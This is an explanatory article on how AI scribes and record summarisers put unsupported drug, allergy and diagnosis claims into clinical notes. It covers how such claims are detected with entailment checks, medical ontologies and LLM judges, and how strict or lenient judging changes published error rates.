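# Reducing hallucinated facts in AI-generated clinical documentation

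## Unsupported claims in clinical notes and how they can be checked

Clinical documentation is the written account of a patient's care, including visit notes, referral letters and discharge summaries. Clinicians increasingly use large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by predicting likely continuations, to write first drafts. An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A record summariser condenses the patient record, which is the electronic file of one patient's earlier notes, medication lists and results, for the clinician who sees the patient next.

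Some AI-generated drafts contain a drug, an allergy or a diagnosis that nobody mentioned and no earlier note contains. An unsupported claim, which most of the literature calls a hallucination, is a statement in a note that its source neither states nor warrants. The source is the material the note is meant to report, which can be the consultation transcript, the patient's record, or both. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the note leaves out. Omissions can be more common than unsupported claims. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 summaries from a tool built on the first version of GPT-4, and counted 46 remarks about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or erroneous content. A reviewer can check for unsupported claims by looking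 for the support behind each sentence in the note, but has to search the source itself to find omissions.

### From speech to note, and from many notes to one

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the scribe's work in three stages. First, a microphone, often the one in the clinician's phone, turns the sound of the room into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech recognition software then creates a transcript by estimating which words most probably produced those numbers, and tries to label each stretch of speech with its speaker. Finally, an LLM receives the transcript and instructions about format, and writes the note by adding one likely continuation after another. The note is usually in SOAP format: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes and measures (objective),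 the assessment, and the plan. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so the LLM cannot go back to the sound and recover a word that the speech recognition software got wrong.

Some scribes also draw on the patient's chart. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes one used at an Amsterdam hospital that can match a spoken "diuretic" to the prescription on file, furosemide 20 mg once daily. The source for such a note is both the transcript and the chart.

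Systems that summarise patient records have a different problem, the amount of text. In *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) generated sections of discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The sections included the Brief Hospital Course, which narrates the patient's stay. For each section, there were on average 64 earlier documents to summarise. Summarisers therefore usually select material before they write. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which GPT-4o first selected the types of note relevant to the patient's complaint, taking 3.7 of about 6 available notes on average, and then wrote a single sentence from them.

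Newer systems search in several steps and show where each statement comes from. Scout, the summariser at Duke University's hospitals, retrieves from notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, and gives every claim a citation that the clinician can open. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks in eleven months, and that a manual review of 187 claims during an earlier trial found no fabricated content. That is a good result, but the sample is small. Zero in 187 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, and at Scout's volume even a fraction of that rate would put many false statements in front of clinicians.

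### Where a false drug or diagnosis can enter

Mishearing is the simplest way for an unsupported claim to enter a note. Meijer and de Jong's scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. A reader will notice that error but may well miss one drug name replaced by another. Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, found only 70 wrong words among 4,865 in a sample of their transcripts, but a low word error rate offers limited reassurance because it gives a drug name and its dose no more weight than any other word.

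The recogniser can also get every word right but attach some of them to the wrong person. Kuhn points out that a clinician's question can then appear in the note as something the patient reported, or a father's heart attack as the patient's own.

Other errors arise while the model writes. It may add details that are missing from the source. In one of the calls that Wrenn and colleagues studied, the physicians mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and GPT-4o added hepatic encephalopathy, a diagnosis that fits both but that neither physician had stated. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (Das, Ahmed and Sakib, 2025) describes a model that summarised a discharge report with no age in it and made the patient 45 years old. A model may also state a possibility as fact. Several times in the transfer calls, the referring physician had considered a medication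 or had it ready, and the summary listed it as given. A physician at the receiving hospital is unlikely to notice this error, because nothing else in the summary indicates whether the patient received the dose.

Record summarisers are especially prone to getting dates wrong. Golchini and colleagues found that GPT-4o attributed events from earlier admissions to the current visit until they added three worked examples to its instructions. These errors are hard to check because a search of the record for a drug's name will find it even if the patient stopped taking it years ago.

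### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is the agreement of a note with its source, while factuality is the agreement of a statement with the world or with medical knowledge, whatever the source contains. In a hypothetical case, a man with type 2 diabetes tells his doctor that he manages it with diet and walking, but the draft note reads, "Type 2 diabetes, on metformin 500 mg twice daily." Metformin is a standard first treatment for the disease and the dose is ordinary, so a pharmacist who saw only the note would find nothing wrong with it. But the man does not take metformin, and the sentence is unfaithful to the consultation.

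Strictly speaking, the sentence is also false about the world, which includes this patient. But a factuality checker usually relies on medical knowledge, which does not include facts about him.

A note can also be faithful to its source when the source is wrong. For example, a patient may report a penicillin allergy that later testing ruled out. A note that records the report is faithful, even though the patient isn't allergic. If the model corrects the error by leaving out the allergy without flagging the omission, the note becomes less faithful, even if it is closer to the truth.

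In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied summaries of BBC news articles and separated intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source lacks. They were willing to accept additions that are true given background knowledge, but found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That rate is out of date because the models are long obsolete, but the question of whether to accept true additions remains. Shing and colleagues argued against accepting them in clinical summaries, where they considered faithfulness far more important, because content without support in the source damages transparency even if it is correct. Their position seems stronger for facts about a patient, because a model can't learn from general training which diabetes medication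 a particular patient takes, as it could learn the year of an election.

Usage varies between papers. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that the two terms mean the same thing if a researcher treats the source as the "fact". Das and colleagues classify omissions as "faithfulness hallucinations".

### Three references for a claim

A reference is whatever a checker compares claims with. For clinical notes, the three main candidates are the transcript, the patient record and general medical knowledge.

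Checking a note against the transcript can show whether someone mentioned metformin, but not whether the speech recogniser transcribed the drug name correctly. If the recogniser produced the wrong name, a checker that relies on the transcript will pass the error because the same name appears in the text. The physicians who rated the transfer-call summaries avoided this problem by listening to the audio instead. A transcript also omits anything nobody said aloud, such as an examination finding or a dose that both parties took as known.

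The patient record shows what earlier clinicians documented, including prescriptions, results, allergies and past diagnoses. It is the only one of the three that can confirm a medication nobody discussed. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because a patient may buy a drug over the counter or get it from another hospital, and the record may not yet show a treatment change made in today's consultation. The record would also appear to confirm the false sentence if the diabetic man had tried metformin in 2019 and nobody had removed the entry.

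Checking a note against general medical knowledge can catch invented drug names, drugs that do not suit the disease, and implausible doses. It cannot show that the patient takes the drug, so every part of the sentence in the metformin case would pass. The check misses plausible errors, which a model that fills gaps with familiar patterns tends to produce.

Matching each claim to the right reference is therefore part of the checker's design. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, checks statements that restate the original abstract against that abstract, and statements that add background against evidence retrieved from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. A visit note has few legitimate claims that add background.

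### Claims, entailment and medical vocabularies

A sentence in a note may be only partly right, so many checkers first split the text into atomic claims, simple sentences that each assert one fact. A prompt in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) splits "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" into five claims: there is a consolidation, it is dense, it is on the left, it is in a lobe, and it is in the lower part of the left lobe. A checker can then reject "left" and keep the rest.

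A note's measured error rate depends on how the note is split into claims. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four LLMs split 2,168 clinical notes and found that some produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. If a note contains one false fact, its error rate is 10% when the splitter finds 10 claims and under 4% when it finds 26.

For each claim the checker then asks about entailment, the relation in which a text, if true, makes a claim true. Munnangi and colleagues give the example of "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan", which entails that there is a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left side. In practice a trained model estimates the relation. Write [d ⊨ c] for 1 if source d entails claim c and 0 if it does not. The fact precision of a set of claims C is then

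P = (1/|C|) Σ [d ⊨ c],

the share of claims that the source supports. Fact recall runs the other way: it is the share of the source's sentences that the claims, taken together, entail, and it falls when a note omits things. A yes-or-no verdict is coarse, and *CARE* (2026) adds a middle grade for claims whose core has support but whose clinical detail is imprecise.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether claims have support. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. Where researchers compared the judges with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably by task. Judges can also favour long or fluent answers and the output of related models, which is a concern when a model from the same family writes the note. Papers disagree about how much clinical inference a judge should accept.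 *AgenticSum* (2026) forbids its judge to use any clinical knowledge, while *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) treats medical inference as distinct from fabrication.

Checkers that use general knowledge need it in a form that software can search, such as an ontology, which is a structured vocabulary of medical concepts and their relations. SNOMED CT, a widely used ontology, consists of concepts, the human-readable terms for them, and relationships that help define their meaning, according to its publisher, SNOMED International. RxNorm covers drugs available in the United States, giving each a standard name (ingredient, strength, dose form) and an identifier, and linking brands to ingredients. It has 14,592 base ingredients, according to *RxNorm Marks Its 20th Anniversary* (2025) in the NLM Technical Bulletin. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines 195 vocabularies, including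 these two, and contains about 3.53 million concepts, according to *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) in the same bulletin. With such a vocabulary, a program can recognise that "HTN" and "high blood pressure" mean the same thing.

Shing and colleagues estimated hallucination by counting medical entities in a generated summary that appeared in neither the source nor the clinician's own summary. This method matches concepts without checking the claims made about them, so it cannot distinguish "diabetes" from "no diabetes" or "mother had diabetes".

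A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Either an ontology or a graph can serve as a knowledge gate, a step that checks a claim against a medical reference and then admits, blocks or rescores it. A gate's usefulness depends on its coverage, the share of claims whose entities appear in the reference. If a claim mentions a drug that the reference lacks, the designer has to decide whether the gate blocks it by default, which may delete a true statement about a new medicine, or admits it, which may let a false one through.

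### How good a checker is

For a checker of notes, recall is the share of all unsupported claims that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A false flag is a supported claim that the checker marks as unsupported. (Fact precision and fact recall, above, measure the note; these measure the checker.)

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) tested an LLM judge on a related task, deciding whether 300 generated texts attributed certain diagnoses to a patient. The judge missed no attributed diagnoses, but a human annotator rejected 19 of its 51 positive verdicts, so its recall was 100% and its precision 63%. In 15 of the 19 errors, the judge inferred the diagnosis from symptoms alone, the same kind of gap-filling that produces unsupported claims.

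High precision is harder to achieve when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a checker catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other 980. Of its 67 flags, 49 are false. A clinician who has to review the flags may soon stop reading them. If software deletes flagged claims automatically, every false flag on a relevant fact removes that fact from the note.

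### Where one can intervene

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) sorts the remedies by technique: better data, changes to the model, external knowledge, and prompting. For a clinical note, sorting them by when they act is more useful.

One can change the model's instructions or source material before it writes the note. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, a scribe that withholds most of the chart history while it interprets the conversation, so that old diagnoses do not appear in the account of today's visit. The drawback is that it cannot use the chart to correct a misheard drug name at that stage.

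While the model writes a note, software can steer its word choice, for instance towards medical concepts that occur in the source. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial products do not offer.

Developers can train a model to prefer faithful text. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses an automatic error detector for this, and the same detector can guide how a finished summary is revised.

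Once a draft note is written, a checker can flag, delete or rewrite claims in it before the clinician signs it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) builds a graph of concepts from the transcript, compares it with the finished draft and has the model add what is missing. It targets omissions, but the same method would also suit unsupported claims, and it does not require changing the original scribe. A hospital that has bought a closed product could add such a step itself, whereas retraining would normally be up to the vendor.

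## What deployed AI scribes get wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and counted the errors in the 565 resulting notes. They found that 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that survived a review designed to reject doubtful cases. When they repeated part of the review with a more lenient instruction, almost every note had one, so the measured error rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Their examples include errors about drugs, allergies and diagnoses.

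### How the study found and tested errors

Of the 142 consultations, 57 came from PriMock57, a public set of recordings in which British clinicians see actors playing patients, and 45 from ACI-Bench, a set of simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40. In 30 of these, they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. An author who did not know about the planted details wrote the remaining 10.

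The three products are anonymised as Scribes A, B and C. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript directly and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, so it accounts for about half of the 565 notes. None had access to a patient record.

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, compared every note with its transcript in twelve passes to find errors. In each of the first eleven, it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a statement attributed to the wrong person, and in the last it looked for anything else. The search was deliberately over-inclusive and produced 13,678 candidate errors. Opus 5 also rated each candidate's importance. Only the 5,898 rated high or medium went on to the next stage, and nobody audited the other 7,780.

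Two models, Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reviewed each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. They were told to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible or if they were uncertain. Acceptable grounds included paraphrase, documentation convention, justified clinical inference and clinical immateriality. A candidate counted as verified if both models upheld it, and a third model, GPT-5.4, decided when they disagreed. Both models refuted 4,663 candidates and both upheld 423. They disagreed on 812, of which GPT-5.4 upheld 195. This left 618 verified findings, about one candidate in ten.

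Opus 5 rejected 90.6% of the candidates it had proposed itself, while GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%.

The number of distinct errors is lower than 618, because several passes could find the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265, though a cruder method that groups similarly worded descriptions gives between 352 and 529. Double counting does not affect the share of notes with at least one finding, so that share is safer to quote.

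### The clinicians' checks

Fox, a doctor, judged 30 candidates without knowing which ones the models had upheld, and accepted 20 of the 21 verified findings among them. In the exception, the note gave a reason and a time for stopping a medication, but the transcript was too uncertain to show that the note was wrong. Hannah Warren-Miell, a clinician with no other part in the study, then judged 16 new candidates and accepted all 12 verified findings among them.

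These results are good, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of genuine errors start at 77% for Fox's set and 76% for Warren-Miell's. Both sets also contained candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, nine in one and four in the other, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. Nearly all the items may have been real errors, or clinicians who are asked to check a flag may tend to agree with it. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the study included no candidates known to be baseless.

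The rejected candidates suggest that the models applied a stricter standard for what counts as an error than a practising clinician would. In two of the four that Warren-Miell saw, a clinician had speculated about a patient's medication, the patient had given an ambiguous "yes", and the scribe had recorded a confirmed list of current drugs. The models did not count either case as an error.

### How many notes had an error

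Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones, 18.3% for the researchers' own scenarios with planted traps and 13.5% for their scenarios without them. The pooled figure therefore depends on the mix of consultations, and the researchers' scenarios lowered it.

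The rates were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues advise against ranking the products on these figures, partly because Scribe A did not have to recognise speech.

The lack of a patient record probably raised the rate. In 93 findings, the scribe invented a name or a sex for the patient. One note called a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. Another recorded the patient as a 32-year-old woman, although he had introduced himself as John Smith. A further 44 findings involved invented dates. For example, when a patient said a pain had started "yesterday", Scribe C wrote a date in August 2026, calculated from the day of the test.

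A scribe connected to the patient record would usually have the patient's name and sex, and would have the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities lowers the share of notes with an error to 27.3%, and excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. These figures don't predict the error rate of connected scribes, because a record might also prevent other errors, or add new ones if its entries are out of date. The study could not measure either effect.

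### Drugs and allergies

The largest group of findings concerns allergies and medication lists. These 111 findings came from 33 consultations and all three products, and they amount to about 47 distinct errors.

One patient was taking ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. Scribe C's medication list instead had nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. A doctor who relied on that note might assume the patient had a circulatory problem, and would not learn about the ibuprofen.

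Scribe C also replaced Cetraben, an emollient that the clinician had prescribed, with cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. The names sound alike, and cetirizine is a common treatment for itching, so it would look plausible in a note about a skin complaint. Cetraben is a British brand, and RxNorm, an American drug list, may well lack it. A knowledge gate that relied on such a list could block the correct name and admit the wrong one.

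The paracetamol error is harder to notice because the drug is right. A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day and said that this was the full dose. Scribe B wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half that dose.

The invented aspirin allergy is potentially the most harmful of these cases. A patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, and although the answer is inaudible on the recording, Scribe B recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, and a false allergy could lead them to withhold it. Checking the patient's record could not rule out the allergy, since the patient might have been reporting a new one.

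In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as issued prescriptions. Fox and colleagues found 14 errors of this kind, from four consultations. They found another 32 in which a scribe recorded a planned investigation as already done, such as an ECG that reception still had to book.

General medical knowledge would not expose any of these errors, because nifedipine and cetirizine are real drugs, 500 mg is an ordinary dose of paracetamol, and some people are allergic to aspirin. Fox and colleagues found the errors by comparison with the consultations' transcripts, which are separate from anything Scribes B and C produced from the audio. A scribe's own transcript might already contain the wrong drug name.

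### Other errors

Fox and colleagues sorted the 618 findings into the broad classes that earlier audits had used. Wrong output, such as an altered dose or date, made up 33.5% and additions made up 29.3%; both are unsupported claims. Omissions made up 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%. The sorting program could not classify the rest.

In ten consultations where the transcript shows that no physical examination happened, Scribe B, Scribe C or both recorded examination findings. In one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The description came from the patient, but the next doctor to read the note would think a colleague had seen the rash.

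Scribes also recorded numbers incorrectly. When a patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of about 7.7%, Scribe B recorded 7.0%. Because 7% is a common treatment target, the error could affect decisions about medication.

In 22 consultations, Scribe A's notes left out a working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. One of these notes contains the advice for gastroenteritis but never mentions the condition. Because these omissions appeared in both of Scribe A's note formats and in neither of the other products, they probably come from how Scribe A builds its notes.

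One type of error did not fit any of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the idea and chose a wrist brace, but two of the products recorded the splint as applied. All 11 findings come from this one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often. The case is useful for designing a checker, because a search of the transcript will find the splint even though the clinician rejected it.

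### The same candidates under a lenient instruction

To measure the effect of the review instruction, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes and had Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidates from them again. They changed only the instruction and the closing question, and kept the note, transcript and model settings the same. The new instruction was to apply the standard of an informal reviewer before sign-off, and to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

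Opus 5 upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. With the lenient instruction, 902 candidates moved from rejected to upheld, and none moved the other way. Because the researchers had stored each model's verdicts separately, they could also compare the effects of changing the model and of adding a second reviewer.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld (of 1,295) | Notes with at least one (of 115) |
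|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models with tiebreak, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The wording of the instruction had by far the largest effect. Replacing Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the same strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. The second model and the tiebreak changed the result by one percentage point.

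The instruction also changes which errors are counted. In the full study, the strict review upheld 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measured values and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content. A reviewer can check both kinds against the text. The review upheld only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, because a reviewer first has to decide whether the fact belonged in the note. A model that re-read 40 of the rejected omissions found that in 10 of them, the fact was in another section of the note.

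Plans or possibilities written up as done or definite had the lowest rate, 4.5%. The choice of antibiotics recorded as two prescriptions is an error of this type, so the true number may be well above the count.

### What an error rate means

An error rate depends on both the scribe and the method used to count its errors. No external standard establishes whether 27.8% or 96.5% is correct for those 115 notes. The strict figure, 27.8%, leaves out errors that clinicians would want corrected, as the 13 rejected candidates suggest. The lenient figure, 96.5%, includes many points that would make no difference to the patient. It also comes from a single model that reviewed a list of suspected errors, and working from such a list may make the model more likely to report errors.

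Other studies also show that the measured error rate depends on how notes are judged. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reports a large drop in its hallucination rate when the judge accepts reasonable clinical inference.

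NHS England's guidance requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, according to Fox and colleagues, but there is no standard way to measure it. Two vendors with equally good products could therefore honestly report different rates. A study of 12,999 note sentences found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, which can't be compared directly with the 31.3% figure because that is a share of notes.

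Counting two products' errors by the same procedure removes only part of the problem, because the comparison can still depend on how strict that procedure is. Under the strict review, the share of candidate errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient review it was 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A hospital choosing between products should therefore decide which errors it cares about before counting them. It could run the published procedure, which cost about $530 in model fees for the 565 notes, on its own consultations. But a small run would not separate similar products, because with 115 notes the 95% interval for the share of notes with an error ran from 20.5% to 36.6%.

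The individual drug errors are better established than the error rate. The strict review upheld them, and anyone can check the false aspirin allergy against the transcript without first deciding what counts as a material error.

### Limits and interests

All the consultations used actors or scripted speakers instead of real patients. Such speakers tend to stay on the subject, while real visits are longer and messier. The study also covers only English-language primary and outpatient care. The review ran once, so nobody knows how much the count would change on a second run. Fox and colleagues did not test which errors a clinician would have corrected before signing the note. Their rates are for drafts, and the rates for finished notes should be lower.

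The work comes from Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* names Sebastian Fox as its chief executive and describes its main product, Composo Align, as a model that scores AI applications against criteria the customer chooses. A case study in ZenML's database of AI deployments mentions a particular focus on healthcare. The company stands to gain if hospitals conclude that scribes make many errors and that vendors' own figures are unreliable.

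Fox and colleagues disclose this interest and state that they used none of their commercial products in the study. They also published the prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings, so readers can check much of the work. They withheld the product names and, citing the vendors' terms of service, the notes themselves, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the figures for each scribe.

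### Reports from patients

Evidence from live use is less systematic. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts volunteered by members of the public. One patient, also a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written summary and had it corrected. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the AI-generated notes did not match what they had meant to say.

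*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more cases from the watchdog's warning, which the Guardian had reported. One scribe swapped a prescribed drug for another with a similar name, much as Scribe C did with Cetraben. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. In a third case, a patient's test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", so the patient was told that the damage was present.

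These accounts confirm that errors of the kind Fox and colleagues found in tests also reach real patients. They don't show how common the errors are, because people with a bad experience are more likely to write in and the poll asked about attitudes, not errors. One contributor said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

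Healthwatch's cases raise doubts about whether clinicians catch errors when they sign off notes. In several of them, the patient noticed an error that the clinician had missed. Patients can only do this if they read their notes and remember the conversation, and they may not recognise a wrong drug name. In Great Britain, the medicines regulator does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and Fox and colleagues point out that this position depends on the review.

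### A summariser connected to the record

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied a different type of tool, the summariser Epic IP Insights, at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. The tool is built into the hospitals' record system, so it has the patient information that the three scribes lacked. Their preprint, summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), covers 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

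The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into small units of content, similar to atomic claims, and marks the hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgements on another 5, where the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 units. On the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

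Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight of the tool's clinical facts was fabricated, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The detector and the physicians disagreed on 9 of the 295 units in five summaries. If the detector flagged those units at its usual rate of 11.79%, it made about 35 flags. If all 9 disagreements were false flags, about a quarter of its flags were wrong, and the true rate would be nearer 9%. The true rate could also be higher than 11.79% if the disagreements were mostly errors that the detector missed, and five summaries are too few to tell which is the case.

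The tool had access to the record but used, on average, only 5.8% of the available notes. Some selection is reasonable because hospital records contain a lot of routine text, but a summary will miss a medication change recorded only in an unused note. When the researchers regenerated 385 summaries, only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals, so two doctors who opened the same chart could read different accounts of the patient.

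The result is far worse than Scout's zero in 187 claims. However, people checked one tool's output and software checked the other's. Given the experiment with review instructions, it would be unwise to attribute the whole gap to the tools, though they may differ that much.

### How often physicians make the same errors

Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes to compare with the scribes' notes. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* for the scribe made by Suki, a company to which they have ties. They took 97 real outpatient visits from October 2024, in five specialties. For each visit, Suki's system wrote one note and a physician wrote another. Two clinicians from the same specialty, who had the recording and transcript, then rated both notes without knowing which was which.

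Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.98), while the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.22, compared with 3.80). Overall, reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%.

The 31% matches the rate in the census by Fox and colleagues only by coincidence. Palm and colleagues asked reviewers one yes-or-no question, whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content, and did not count omissions. Each reviewer had to decide what qualified as a hallucination, and their standards were fairly strict, since they reported hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes. The 11-point difference between AI and physicians' notes is more informative than either rate because the same reviewers answered the same question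 about both.

Even so, the 20% figure does not measure the error rate of ordinary medical practice, because the physicians who wrote the comparison notes worked from recordings of visits they had not attended. A treating doctor knows things that nobody said aloud, such as what an examination showed, but usually writes from memory, so the rate in ordinary practice could be higher or lower. The visits were also a selected group. The researchers screened 930, and only 126 were eligible after they excluded recordings that could identify a patient or had very poor sound. The system dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the scribes on sale now.

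Two smaller comparisons also put clinicians slightly ahead on accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The clinicians' notes scored 4.83 out of 5 for accuracy and the scribe's 4.67, although the scribe's notes scored higher overall. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions with another tool built into Epic's record system. Residents changed less of the AI-written hospital course summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior physicians who reviewed them flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. If residents edit less because a draft reads well, a low editing rate is not evidence that the summaries are accurate.

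## How strict a hallucination judge should be

In the census of three scribes, changing the reviewer's instruction raised the share of notes with an error from about a quarter to nearly all. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, an April 2026 study from the research group of Augnito, a clinical documentation software company, argues for a lenient judge. The group contends that much of what strict judges call hallucination is ordinary medical writing. On the same notes, it measured a hallucination rate of 35.2% with a strict judge and 9.1% with a judge that accepts clinical inference.

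### Two judges for the same notes

The Augnito team had an LLM write a SOAP note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts from cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties. An LLM judge then extracted the claims in each note and compared them with the transcript.

The strict judge had to flag every claim that nobody had directly stated. If a patient said the pain came "after I eat" and the note had "postprandial pain", the judge flagged it because the word "postprandial" was not in the transcript.

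The second judge, which the team calls inference-aware, first checks whether the facts extracted from the transcript contain a direct mention, synonym or paraphrase of each claim. If they do, it accepts the claim. Otherwise it checks whether the claim is a "medically reasonable inference", a standard summary phrase or a more technical wording of something said, and accepts the claim if so. It flags claims that fail both checks. The prompt also lists claims that it must always flag: a drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the facts, a diagnosis that the symptoms do not suggest, a procedure or test nobody mentioned, and anything that contradicts the transcript.

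For each claim, software also searches a knowledge base and adds the entries it finds to this judge's input. The knowledge base combines SNOMED CT, ICD-10 (the international classification of diagnoses) and open drug resources that link brand names to generic ones.

The team sorts claims into five tiers, with the second tier split in two. The examples below are its own.

| Tier | In the transcript | In the note | Strict judge | Inference-aware judge |
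|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2a. Paraphrase | Pain after every meal | Postprandial pain | Flags | Accepts |
| 2b. Brand or generic name | Glucophage | Metformin | Flags | Accepts |
| 3. Inference | Burning upper-stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Flags | Accepts |
| 4. Speculation | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Flags | Flags |
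| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies alcohol | Alcohol-related condition | Flags | Flags |

The example for tier 4 is really a contradiction, so the boundary between the last two tiers is unclear. This does not affect the rates, because both judges flag both tiers.

### What the three rates establish

Human annotators put the hallucination rate at 10.4%, close to the inference-aware judge's 9.1%. The Augnito team says this confirms that the strict judge's extra flags came from the design of the evaluation, not from errors in the notes.

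The figures show that the strict judge was too strict by the annotators' standard. Even if it caught every claim they flagged, the other 24.8 percentage points of its flag rate came from claims they accepted. At least 70% of its flags were therefore false, assuming the annotators rated the same claims.

These figures are much weaker evidence of whether the inference-aware judge was right, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same ones. For example, if the annotators flagged 104 of 1,000 claims and the judge flagged 91, all 91 could be among the 104, or none could be. If none were, the judge would miss every error the annotators found, but the two would still agree on 80.5% of the claims, because neither would have flagged the other 805. The team did not report how often the judge and the annotators agreed on individual claims.

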